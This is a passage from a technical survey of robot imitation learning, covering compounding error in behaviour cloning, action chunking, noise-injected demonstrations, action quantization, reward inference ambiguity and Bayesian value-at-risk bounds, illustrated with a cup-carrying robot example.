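The error on the recordings is small because the demonstrator corrects so well that x is almost zero for most of the run, and any rule of the form u = kx gives nearly the right command when x is near zero. The error also poorly predicts how the learner will move on its own. A learner with u = −0.3x would have a summed squared error of about 0.00002, which is less than half this error but of the same order, and its distance from the path would shrink by 10% at each decision. High recoverability doesn't help either, because the demonstrator could bring the gripper back at any moment but doesn't take over in an ordinary run.

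This example only illustrates the mechanism, and the failure it shows is easier to avoid than those constructed in the research papers. The system is unstable to begin with, and a learner that knew the rule had the form u = kx could calculate k = −0.7 from a single recorded pair.

### Two systems that look the same in the recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even when the system is stable without feedback and the demonstrator keeps it stable with feedback. At the centre of the proof are two such systems, each with its own demonstrator. Their state has two coordinates, p and q, and the robot gives two commands, u₁ and u₂. With one choice of constants, rounded, they are:

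| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.25p + 0.375q + u₁ | −0.94p + 0.375q + u₁ |
| Next q | −0.375p + 0.5q + u₂ | 0.5q + u₂ |
| Demonstrator's u₁ | −1.25p − 0.375q | 0.94p − 0.375q |
| Demonstrator's u₂ | 0.375p | 0 |

Whenever p is zero, the demonstrator sets u₁ to −0.375q, p stays at zero and q halves in both systems, so their recordings are identical. A learner can copy this response to q, but it has to guess a response to p, such as u₁ = ap − 0.375q. The next p is then (1.25 + a)p in system A and (a − 0.94)p in system B. System A is stable only if a lies between −2.25 and −0.25, and system B only if a lies between −0.06 and 1.94. These ranges don't overlap, so every choice of a makes p grow in at least one system. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.16, makes p grow by about 9% per decision in both, or nearly 90-fold over 50 decisions.

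Both systems would be stable if the robot gave no commands. In system A, a positive p pushes q down, and q then pulls p back. The demonstrator's command cancels that pull and corrects p directly instead. The learner has seen only the cancellation, so it copies that without the correction.

Something still has to push p away from zero. Half of the demonstrations therefore start in a separate region, where the right command follows a complicated curve. The demonstrator's command there brings p exactly to zero at the next decision. The learner knows the curve only approximately, so it lands slightly off. From then on, for some system in the family,

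rollout error ≥ c × min(1.05^H × e, ceiling)

where c is a constant and e is, up to another constant, the smallest total command error on the demonstrator's states that any method can guarantee with the same number of demonstrations. Growth of 5% per decision doubles the error every 14 decisions. Over 200 decisions the factor is about 17,000, whereas the H²ε bound for discrete choices multiplies the expected number of mistakes on the demonstrator's states by only 200.

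The result covers policies whose commands depend only on the current state, change gradually with it and are equally random in every state. A network trained to minimise squared error usually fits this description. The bound holds for any learning method, so it also applies to rewards inferred from recordings alone. It assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to commands. A learner with that knowledge could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

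Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without feedback, any method that learns only from the recordings can suffer an error that doubles at each decision, up to a fixed ceiling, whatever type of policy it uses. At that rate, an initial error of one millionth would grow to about 1 after 20 decisions. The proof needs a state with at least 43 variables for a run of 100 decisions.

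### Policies and recordings that escape the bound

With fewer variables, a more complex policy can sometimes keep errors from growing. Suppose that x(t+1) is either 1.2x(t) + u(t) or −1.2x(t) + u(t), and the learner doesn't know which. Any fixed rule u = kx makes x grow in at least one case. A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = +1.2x brings x to zero within two decisions in either case, although in one of them x first grows to 2.4 times its size. A policy with memory could also work out the sign from the system's response to its last command. Simchowitz and colleagues show that choosing between the two commands at random also helps, because each attempt has an even chance of bringing x to zero.

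They tested several kinds of learned policy in simulation on a four-dimensional version of system A. Each policy had 8,192 demonstrations, so a shortage of data did not cause the deviation. As plain cloning trained longer, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the deviation in its own runs rose. Diffusion Policy deviated less. When it executed four or eight commands at a time without observing the state in between, it deviated even less, and the deviation no longer grew exponentially.

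Random commands did better than every learned policy over the 32 decisions of the test. They caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate because the system is stable without feedback. The test measured only how far the state strayed in a direction where the demonstrator stays at zero. It did not measure success at a task such as putting a cup on a shelf, which random commands would never achieve.

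Better recordings can also remove the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of plain cloning grows at most in proportion to the horizon if the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the recorded states are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying along a thin path. This holds even if the system is unstable without control. A smooth policy that gives nearly the right command throughout a region must also respond in nearly the right way to small departures within it.

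In the one-number example, suppose the demonstrations start anywhere within 10 centimetres of the path, with every distance equally likely. The learner with u = −0.1x would then have an average summed squared error of 0.0016, about 33 times as large as before, and would fit the recordings visibly worse than a learner with the right rule. A skilled demonstrator who always starts from the same place and follows the same smooth path provides little of this variation. Fifty such recordings may therefore be less informative than fifty in which the person repeatedly has to correct back towards the path.

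### Executing commands in short blocks

Many robot policies predict a block of future commands and execute several of them before using new camera images, a practice known as action chunking. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without feedback, even though the robot ignores new information while a block is running.

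Imagine two runs that are a distance D apart at the start of a block of ℓ commands. With C = 1, the definition of stability gives

distance at the end of the block ≤ (ρ^ℓ + ℓ L ρ^(ℓ−1)) × D

The first term is what remains of the original distance between the two runs. The second comes from differences between their commands, which the policy planned from different starting states. Those differences also shrink over the block, provided the policy plans as it would for a system it can keep stable. That system need not match the real one. If the bracket is below 1, the two runs are closer together at the end of the block than at the start.

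Under the formula with L = 1, blocks of three commands are enough when a disturbance halves at each decision (ρ = 0.5), but 35 are needed when it shrinks by only 10% (ρ = 0.9). Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough blocks, the squared distance from the demonstrator's path, summed over a run, is at most a constant multiple of the squared command error on the demonstrator's states. The constant doesn't depend on the horizon.

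The test used a simulated task in which an arm hangs up a tool, with 50 or 100 demonstrations from a network that always acts the same way in the same state. The learner saw the full state, so hidden information could not explain the results. Executing slightly longer blocks of commands raised the success rate sharply. Predicting a long block but executing only its first command did not have this effect, so the benefit came mainly from acting without feedback. The success rate fell again with very long blocks.

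In an unstable system, blocks make errors larger. Without feedback, a deviation in the one-number example grows by 20% at every decision, so a block of eight commands multiplies it by 4.3 before the policy can respond. Zhang and colleagues found that action chunking performed very badly in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose dynamics are unstable without feedback.

### Adding noise while the demonstrator acts

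For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues instead change how demonstrations are recorded. In half the demonstrations, the computer adds a small random disturbance to each command before executing it, but records the command the demonstrator intended. The disturbance pushes the robot off its path, so the recording shows how the demonstrator brings it back.

Suppose the disturbance in the one-number example can take any value between −0.01 and 0.01, equivalent to a centimetre either way. The demonstrator's x then keeps moving instead of settling at zero. Over 50 decisions, the summed squared error of the learner with u = −0.1x rises from 0.00005 to about 0.0008, so training penalises the incorrect rule much more heavily.

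Random noise works in systems with many variables because it enters through the commands, just as the learner's own mistakes do. It therefore moves the robot furthest in the directions where mistakes grow fastest, so the recordings contain the most corrections where the learner needs them most. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for smooth systems that the demonstrator keeps stable, the squared deviation from the demonstrator's path is at most proportional to the horizon times the squared command error on the mixed recordings. One round of recording is enough for this guarantee, and nobody has to watch the learned policy run or correct its mistakes.

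The other half of the demonstrations are recorded without noise because a disturbed demonstrator may rarely visit the states of an undisturbed run. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which a policy fits every noisy demonstration perfectly but still acts wrongly where the undisturbed demonstrator comes to rest.

Experiments in HalfCheetah compared noise levels over runs of 300 decisions. The larger levels significantly improved performance, to about that of DAgger, which needs repeated advice from the demonstrator. The highest level changed each command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. At that level, it was essential to record the intended commands, because networks trained on the disturbed ones failed catastrophically.

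Humanoid, a simulated figure with two arms and two legs, falls over more easily. Plain random noise reliably improved performance on Humanoid, while DAgger and DART (which fits the noise to the learner's errors) sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues limited the noise to a level at which falls cut the recorded time to 80% of the maximum. Unlike the simulated figure, a real humanoid may break or land on someone when it falls.

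The demonstrators in both tests were trained networks that respond to a disturbance at the next decision. A person steering a robot arm takes longer to react and may be unable to correct random jolts during a delicate grasp. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous work.

### Rounding commands to a finite list

Some vision-language-action models divide the range of each command into bins and predict a bin instead of a real number. The learner can then match the demonstrator's bin exactly, so the log loss works as it does for discrete choices. However, the robot still executes a rounded command. With 256 bins between −1 and 1, the rounding error is up to 0.004, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

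*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* gives conditions under which these small errors do not grow exponentially. For a demonstrator whose actions are partly random, and with N demonstrations and K candidate policies, the loss is at most of the order of

H √(log K / N) + H² × rounding error

The first condition is that disturbances to the demonstrator's runs die out exponentially. The second is that the probability the policy gives each bin changes little between neighbouring states, so a robot slightly off the demonstrator's path chooses much as it would have on the path. The remaining difference then fades because of the first condition.

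A demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state cannot meet the second condition, because the bin has to change abruptly somewhere. The paper therefore uses a weaker version that ignores small differences between commands. Equal bins meet this version if the demonstrator's commands change gradually, because crossing a boundary between bins changes the executed command only slightly.

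Codebooks that a network learns from the recorded commands can fail this test. Even if their average rounding error is tiny on the demonstrator's states, they can give two nearly identical commands codes that stand for very different movements. The paper constructs a stable system in which a robot using such a codebook loses a fixed amount of performance per decision, even with unlimited data. Low average error on the recordings is therefore not enough to choose between rounding methods.

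The paper also proves that in the worst case no method can bring the loss below the order of H × (1/N + rounding error). It gets closer to this limit by using a learned simulator to plan a whole run from the starting state, which the robot then executes without further observations. If the system is stable and the simulator is good, this replaces H² by H in the rounding term. However, the robot arm would also continue its plan if somebody reached for the cup, so the paper's suggestion of planning only over short stretches is more practical.

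### How much of this applies to real arms

The exponential bounds concern the worst system in a family constructed to prove them. They rule out a general guarantee for simple policies trained on recordings alone, but they don't show how often a real arm behaves like system A. In many arms, a fast low-level controller adds stability that the one-number example lacks. The policy sends a target position, and the controller drives the motors towards it, correcting the joints many times between the policy's decisions. Zhang and colleagues argue that the controller makes the arm stable without feedback from the policy, and that this stability explains why action chunking works on arms and fails on HalfCheetah.

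How much stability the controller supplies depends on its settings, known as gains. A stiff controller holds the arm close to its target but also pushes harder against anything in the way. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) develops a theory of how gains affect the growth of errors in a cloned policy. Stability does not guarantee safety, since a good controller will follow a wrong target accurately even if somebody's hand is there. It also does not extend to the objects being moved, so a cup that has tilted past its tipping point keeps falling however steadily the arm holds its position.

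*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the assumption in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added an error about as large as the policy's usual one to a single command, then replayed the rest unchanged. A state counted as stable if the resulting deviation shrank fast enough to at least halve over 24 steps, and as unstable if it grew fast enough to at least double. Between 0% and 5.5% of states were stable and between 3% and 31% were unstable, depending on the task and the source of the states. The rest showed no clear change.

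Between 40% and 85% of the states were unstable when measured over only eight steps. Deviations typically grew quickly at first and then levelled off, which Goyal attributes to the geometry of the tasks. This pattern differs from both the steady shrinking that Zhang and colleagues assume and the sustained exponential growth in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction. A deviation that levels off may still be harmful if the task needs a precise grasp, as with Kripner and Straka's chess king.

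Letting the policy respond after every command often stopped the deviation from clearly growing, but rarely made it shrink. Only 3 to 88 states per task were clearly stable with the policy in the loop. Standard training had given the policies little practice in recovering from errors. These measurements come from simulators and follow one error at a time, so they don't show how errors combine over a whole run.

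Policies that predict a single command at a time often fail in practice. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain cloning of this kind succeeded in 0.5% of runs, averaged over 51 manipulation tasks, and the best of five modified versions succeeded in 9.8%. The success rates alone don't show that compounding error was responsible. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues propose another cause: human demonstrators act on things they remember and the policy cannot see. A policy that sees only the last two images can't tell how long a pause has lasted, so it may go on pausing. Executing a block of commands gets it past the pause.

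To separate the two explanations, Zeng and colleagues wrote programs that demonstrate how to attach a leg to a table in simulation. One program used only the current and previous states, so a policy given two images had all the information it needed. With 200 or more of these demonstrations, the policy did best when it took a new observation after every command. With 100, it did best with blocks of four commands, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to compounding error. When they added hidden pauses and repeated movements to the program, longer blocks helped at every number of demonstrations they tried. They suggest that the benefit Zhang and colleagues found in the tool-hanging task may have come from its small number of demonstrations. Compounding error is therefore still a serious concern for robots trained on 50 or 100 demonstrations.

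Blocks also directly reduce safety. At 20 commands a second, a block of 32 lasts 1.6 seconds, in which an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 80 centimetres. Unless a separate safety system stops it, the arm won't respond to a hand that appears just after the block begins. Zeng and colleagues found that a longer memory can make blocks unnecessary, but it may take more data. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden pauses, policies with a memory of 12 to 20 images that executed fewer than four commands at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with a memory of two images. With 200 demonstrations, the longer-memory policies still did worse when they executed fewer than four commands at a time.

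## Rewards inferred from few demonstrations

Suppose the cup robot has wheels, and a person has driven it 50 times from the kitchen to the dining table, always down the same aisle. On the next run, a chair blocks the aisle. A cloned policy has no example of going another way. Inverse reinforcement learning might do better, because a reward describes what the driving was meant to achieve. If the reward penalises distance and collisions, a planner can find a new route. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloned policy as tied to its training dynamics, whereas a reward can in principle transfer to new ones. But the reward has to be correct along the new route, which the demonstrations don't cover.

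### Rewards that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose the shortest way past the chair crosses a rug. Each metre of driving carries a penalty of 1. Under one reward, crossing the rug carries no extra penalty. Under another, it carries an extra penalty of 10, because a child often plays there. When the aisle is clear, the route over the rug is 5 metres longer, so a person who always takes the best route uses the aisle under either reward. All 50 demonstrations therefore fit both rewards perfectly, and 5,000 demonstrations with a clear aisle would too.

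Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards are impossible to tell apart in this way. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, even unlimited data leave the reward almost unconstrained in states the demonstrator never visits. It only has to be low enough that going there would not have been the better choice. The rug could therefore carry any penalty, or a bonus of up to 5, since a larger bonus would have drawn the person out of the aisle.

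Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding 3 to the reward for entering the aisle and subtracting 3 for leaving it does not change the best route to the table. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to different behaviour. The two rug rewards lead to the same route while the aisle is clear but to different routes once it is blocked, so the danger here comes from environment shift.

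A change in physics can cause the same problem in a familiar state if the reward depends on an action's outcome. Suppose a towel dropped into a basket is equally likely to land flat or crumpled. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 3 for flat and −1 for crumpled, so both fit the same demonstrations. With a towel that always crumples, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new physics changes an action's outcomes, a reward that fits the old data can have any average value under the new physics. This result does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

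Villin and colleagues compared cloning and reward learning under changed physics, in simulated worlds with 20 states and five actions. The demonstrator had the same reward in every world. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, using either one world or a set of ten, and was then tested in 1,000 worlds it had not seen. The scores below are losses in the worst test world, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

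| Method | Training worlds that differ evenly | Training worlds that differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning in one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward inferred in one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One policy imitating the demonstrator across several worlds | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward inferred from several worlds in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from worlds the learner chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

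A reward inferred in a single world transferred worse than cloned actions did. In the even set, most of the improvement came from seeing the demonstrator in several worlds, since a method that learned no transferable reward also did well there. In the uneven set, reward learning had a large advantage only when the learner chose where to ask for demonstrations.

Villin and colleagues also prove that the loss in a new world has two parts. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training worlds reveal, so more demonstrations in those worlds don't reduce it. In the rug example, one demonstration with the aisle blocked is more useful than thousands with it clear.

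### How planning makes reward errors worse

A cloned policy reaches unfamiliar states by mistake, whereas a planner steers towards states with a high inferred reward, including any where the reward is high only because it is wrong. Planning can therefore raise the probability, in the harm sum, of exactly those states whose harm the reward leaves out.

This happens even if the errors average out to zero. Suppose 20 routes are equally good, and the inferred cost of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. The planner picks the route with the lowest inferred cost, and that route's true cost is on average 5.6 higher. With 1,000 routes, the gap grows to 9.7. In a related result, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that optimising an imperfect reward past a critical point often worsens performance on the true objective, across a wide range of environments. The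 paper proposes an early-stopping rule and proves that it avoids this decline.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that a learned reward can seem good for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new one. They learned their rewards from preferences rather than demonstrations, using a program that compared pairs of short clips and usually chose the one with the higher true reward. Researchers normally judge such a reward by the policy trained alongside it, but McKinney and colleagues froze the finished reward and used it to train new policies from scratch.

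In HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, giving the first policy more training between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled first policy produces mostly clips of good running, so the comparisons include few examples of the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

In a second task, the true reward was for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first policies rarely went outside, and the reward networks gave some outside states falsely high values. Some of the new policies earned almost none of the true reward. Averaging five reward networks lowered these false values, and every new policy did at least as well as the policy trained alongside the reward. Demonstrations of successful runs are just as one-sided as the clips of good running, so rewards inferred from them may fail in the same way. But McKinney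 and colleagues cite a method that inferred rewards from demonstrations and used them to train new policies to the demonstrator's level.

Many current reward models for robots score a video of the robot against a written instruction. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that these models score unsafe behaviour too highly because their training data consist mostly of successes. They tested three models on pairs of real robot runs that people had ranked. The models' rankings matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking and placing, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards.

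The training method partly explains this. ReWiND, one of the models, learns to predict what fraction of a successful demonstration has passed, so a run that looks like steady progress scores well even if something spills. When Tian and colleagues gave another model videos of real failures before it scored new runs, its rankings moved closer to people's.

A policy trained with a correct reward can still fail in a new scene. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), policies trained to pick up a green pepper were tested on picking up garlic in a new scene. A reward calculated from the simulator's physical state still worked there, but the policy trained with it failed. Only the policy trained with a reward from a learned world model succeeded. A reward that still works in a new scene is therefore most useful if the robot can plan or train again there.

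### Weighing all the rewards that fit

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives every candidate reward R a probability instead of settling on one. It starts from a prior, P(R), and updates it with the demonstrations:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) · P(R)

The result is called the posterior. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, needs a model of how people choose their actions. The usual model is

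P(demonstrations | R) = Π exp(c · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c · Q(s, b))

where the product runs over the recorded state-action pairs and b runs over the actions available in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward under R from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number c sets how far to trust the demonstrator. With c = 0, people choose at random. With a very large c, they almost always choose the best action.

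Suppose the prior probability that the rug carries an extra penalty is 0.3, and each demonstration counts as one choice between the aisle and the rug. With c = 2, a person for whom the rug carries no extra penalty takes the aisle with probability 1/(1 + e^−10), so the probability of 50 aisle runs in a row is 0.998. If the rug does carry the penalty, that probability is practically 1. The demonstrations therefore leave the probability of the penalty at 0.30.

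Most problems have too many possible rewards to list, so the program draws a sample from the posterior. It starts with a set of reward weights, makes a small random change and solves the planning problem again to compute how probable the new weights are. If they are more probable than the old ones, the program keeps them. If they are half as probable, it keeps them half of the time. Over a long run, it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Solving a planning problem at every step takes a lot of computation, which is one reason most of the experiments below use small simulated worlds.

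### Brown and Niekum's bound

The policy loss is how much less total reward the robot's policy earns than the best policy, measured under the same reward R. The true R is unknown, but *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses the sampled rewards to calculate how large the loss could plausibly be.

In the rug example, the reward function that treats the rug as harmless is more probable, at 0.7. A robot that plans with it crosses the rug when the chair blocks the aisle. Suppose the only other route, through the hall, is a few centimetres longer, which barely reduces the reward. Crossing the rug loses nothing if the rug is harmless and 10 if it is penalised, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

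The 95% value-at-risk is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with at least 95% probability. Here the loss is 0 with only 70% probability, so the 95% value-at-risk is 10.

To estimate this from N sampled rewards, Brown and Niekum calculate the policy loss under each one and sort the losses from smallest to largest. A small sample might miss some of the bad cases, so they read the answer from slightly above the 95th percentile. For 95% confidence, the position in the sorted list is

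k = Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

where α = 0.95. With 1,000 samples, k is 961. In the rug example, about 300 of the 1,000 losses equal 10, so the 961st is 10 as well. The 95% confidence refers only to the luck of the sampling. It doesn't cover the possibility that the model of the demonstrator or the list of features is wrong.

They tested the bound in 200 random grid worlds of 81 squares with eight kinds of terrain. The robot had to infer the terrain costs from simulated demonstrations. In a comparison with an earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, the average amounts by which the two exceeded the true loss were:

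| Demonstrations | 95% value-at-risk bound | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The value-at-risk bound was at or above the true loss in 98% of the worlds. The earlier bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the value-at-risk bound is after one. No loss in these worlds can exceed 20, so the earlier bound's values in the table give no information about the true loss.

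The earlier bound needs so much data because it rests on weaker assumptions. It is based on an estimate of how often the demonstrator encounters each feature, and it holds for any reward that depends on those features. Brown and Niekum's bound also uses the demonstrator's choices and the available alternatives, and it gives little weight to improbable rewards. Their test suited these assumptions because they drew the true rewards at random, in line with the uniform prior, and used an optimal demonstrator.

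A driving simulation tested whether bounds computed from one demonstration of safe driving, 100 decisions long, could rank three policies correctly. One policy avoided collisions but preferred the right-hand lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. The value-at-risk bound ranked them correctly, at 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 respectively. A worst-case bound based on features alone ranked the safe policy last, because that policy's choice of lanes differed most from the demonstration.

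Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy, changing one action at a time to reduce the value-at-risk. In a small grid world, the improved policy avoided a type of terrain whose reward was uncertain. In the rug example, the same method would send the robot through the hall.

Value-at-risk can also miss rare, large losses. If crossing the rug has a 4% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 and otherwise causes none, its 95% value-at-risk is 0, although the expected loss is 40. The conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, is 800. Brown and Niekum note that this measure could replace value-at-risk in their method.

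Both measures can still miss rare, severe harm because the policy loss under each reward is averaged over many runs. The bounds for cloning can also miss such harm.

### Choosing demonstrations and knowing when to stop

The robot can use the same calculation to decide which demonstration to ask for. Suppose it asks the person to drive with the aisle blocked. If the rug is harmless, the two remaining routes are almost equally good, so the person takes the hall about half the time. If the reward penalises crossing the rug, the person almost always takes the hall. Seeing the person cross the rug once would practically rule out the penalty, and the value-at-risk would fall to 0.

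If the person takes the hall instead, the probability of a high penalty for crossing the rug rises to 46%, and a second hall run raises it to 63%. The robot then plans to use the hall too, which loses almost nothing under either reward, so the value-at-risk is close to 0 even though the size of that penalty is still uncertain. Choosing safely may need less information than learning all of the person's preferences.

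*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) automates this procedure. The program finds the state with the highest value-at-risk, asks the person what to do there, updates the posterior and repeats until every state's value-at-risk is below a chosen limit. In one test, a single demonstration of placing a vase on a table might mean that the vase belongs in the centre, near a cup or anywhere on the table. The program compared 50 random table layouts and asked about the riskiest, which led to smaller placement errors than asking about random layouts. In a grid world with barriers, where a run could start from any square, choosing questions at random took on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as choosing them by risk to bring the worst loss close to zero.

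The state with the highest value-at-risk isn't always the right one to ask about. The robot's loss from the kitchen door onward includes the later rug crossing, but asking how to leave the kitchen reveals nothing about the rug. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified this flaw and instead chose questions by how much the answers were expected to reveal about mistakes in the policy. In grid worlds with 100 squares and two starting points, a version that concentrates on states the robot is likely to visit eliminated the true loss within 50 questions and did better than Brown and colleagues' method. When the robot could start from any square, the two methods performed about equally well.

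Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the average number of demonstrations their basic method needs. For a world of 100 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and the accuracy they aimed for in the experiment, the bound is more than a trillion. The proof guarantees that the method eventually succeeds, but only the experiments provide evidence that it needs few demonstrations.

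A person teaching a robot also needs to know when to stop giving demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, treat this as a safety problem and call it demonstration sufficiency. In their example, an expert teaches a hospital robot to lift patients out of bed and keeps giving demonstrations until the bound on the robot's loss falls below a limit set in advance.

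Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a practical test of whether a robot has enough demonstrations. To make the limit easier to interpret, they divided the policy loss by the loss of a random policy. A ratio of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than chance. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when the 95% value-at-risk of this ratio falls below a chosen threshold.

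Trinh and colleagues compared their test with two simpler stopping rules in four simulated tasks: a grid world, driving, landing a spacecraft and avoiding lava. One rule stops when the policy correctly predicts a held-out set of demonstrations. In the grid world and driving, the test was about as reliable as this rule or better, and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations. The other rule stops when several demonstrations in a row leave the policy unchanged. It was much less reliable than the test, because similar demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged. In the rug example, it would stop after a few trips down the aisle.

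In a study with 11 people, Trinh and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3. Their test needed demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid world and 25% in driving, compared with 45% to 69% for the other rules. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Older bounds would have required between 64,963 and 3.65 million demonstrations in grid worlds, depending on the bound and the threshold, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. In separate simulations, letting the robot choose the states reduced the number of demonstrations needed by about another 13%.

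A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean low harm. If a robot acting at random would lose 100 units of reward and crossing the rug loses 10, the ratio is 0.1. The robot would pass the test at a threshold of 0.3 even if it assigned 100% probability to the penalty and crossed the rug anyway. The threshold is useful for safety only if someone works out how much actual harm it permits.

### When the assumptions fail

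The value of c can determine whether the bound gives a warning. Suppose the person drives over the rug by accident in one of the 50 demonstrations. With c = 2, this slip is so improbable under the costly reward that the reward's probability falls from 0.30 to about one in a billion, and the value-at-risk of crossing the rug drops from 10 to 0. With c = 0.5, which allows for more carelessness, the probability of the costly reward is still 0.13 and the value-at-risk stays at 10.

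Brown and Niekum saw the same effect with a simulated demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but c = 50 often gave bounds below the true loss. Trinh and colleagues found their test fairly robust to occasional mistakes, as it misclassified demonstrations as sufficient in fewer than 5% of cases until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In their study with people, 14% of demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in driving were suboptimal.

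People also depart from the model systematically. For example, a driver may stick to the aisle out of habit. With c = 0.5, 50 aisle runs in a row would raise the probability that the reward penalises crossing the rug from 0.30 to 0.96, even if the person didn't mind the rug. This error makes the robot more cautious, but others could make it less cautious.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a very slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that any realistic model of human behaviour will be wrong to some degree. If the model is wrong in an unknown way, the bound is useful at best for comparing policies or choosing questions, and its 95% level is not guaranteed to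 hold.

The bound also fails if the reward has no feature for the hazard. If the rug and bare floor have the same features, every sampled reward scores crossing them equally, so the value-at-risk is 0 whether or not a child plays on the rug, and further demonstrations don't change it. The robot can also learn the wrong feature. In an example from *GIFT* (2026), a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, and the robot learns to avoid laptops instead of keeping liquids away from anything that water could damage. It might then carry the coffee over a camera. The bound can account for this ambiguity only if its candidate rewards include both explanations.

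A few demonstrations can be enough to infer a reward that generalises, given suitable features. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) infer a reward from five demonstrations by tracking points on relevant objects, such as the gripper, the object it handles and the target. A language model writes a short program that measures progress from these points, and a numerical search sets its constants. In three tasks on a real robot arm, including opening a box and unscrewing a bulb, the same reward worked with new object positions, camera angles and objects.

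The choice of tracked objects also limits what the reward can penalise. Unless a bystander's hand is tracked, contact with it does not directly affect the measure of progress. Xu and colleagues prove that their reward does not change which policy is best for the original success signal, so if that signal is 1 for an open box and 0 otherwise, the best policy may still trap somebody's fingers.

The third assumption is that the robot can correctly predict what its actions will do. Bajgar and colleagues assume that it has a correct model of everything except the reward. Brown and Niekum's driving test had no such model, but their program had to learn the values of actions by practising in a simulator, which may also be wrong. Suppose the edge of the rug tips over the cup in one crossing out of five, and each spill reduces the reward by 50. If the rug is flat in the robot's model, the calculation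 omits this expected loss of 10 per crossing under every sampled reward. The bound then applies only to the modelled room, and the spills would show up only in trial runs over the real rug.

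## Simulation tests under changed conditions

Trials on a real robot are slow and expensive, so researchers run most tests in simulators. To test generalisation, they train a policy on demonstrations from one range of conditions and first run it under those conditions as a control. They then change one thing, such as the position or shape of the cup, the colour of the table, the clutter on the shelf or the wording of the instruction, and run the policy again. They keep everything else the same, so any difference in success beyond chance comes from that change. The change is a deliberate environment shift, but a policy that moves badly in the new scene also adds policy-induced shift.

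The control matters because published success rates come from different set-ups. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) reran four published policies on a block-stacking task before changing anything. Some scored below their published figures, which several developers had measured with more time per run. Anyone who compared results under the changed conditions with the published figures would have wrongly blamed the change for part of the drop.

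### Redrawn starts and swapped objects

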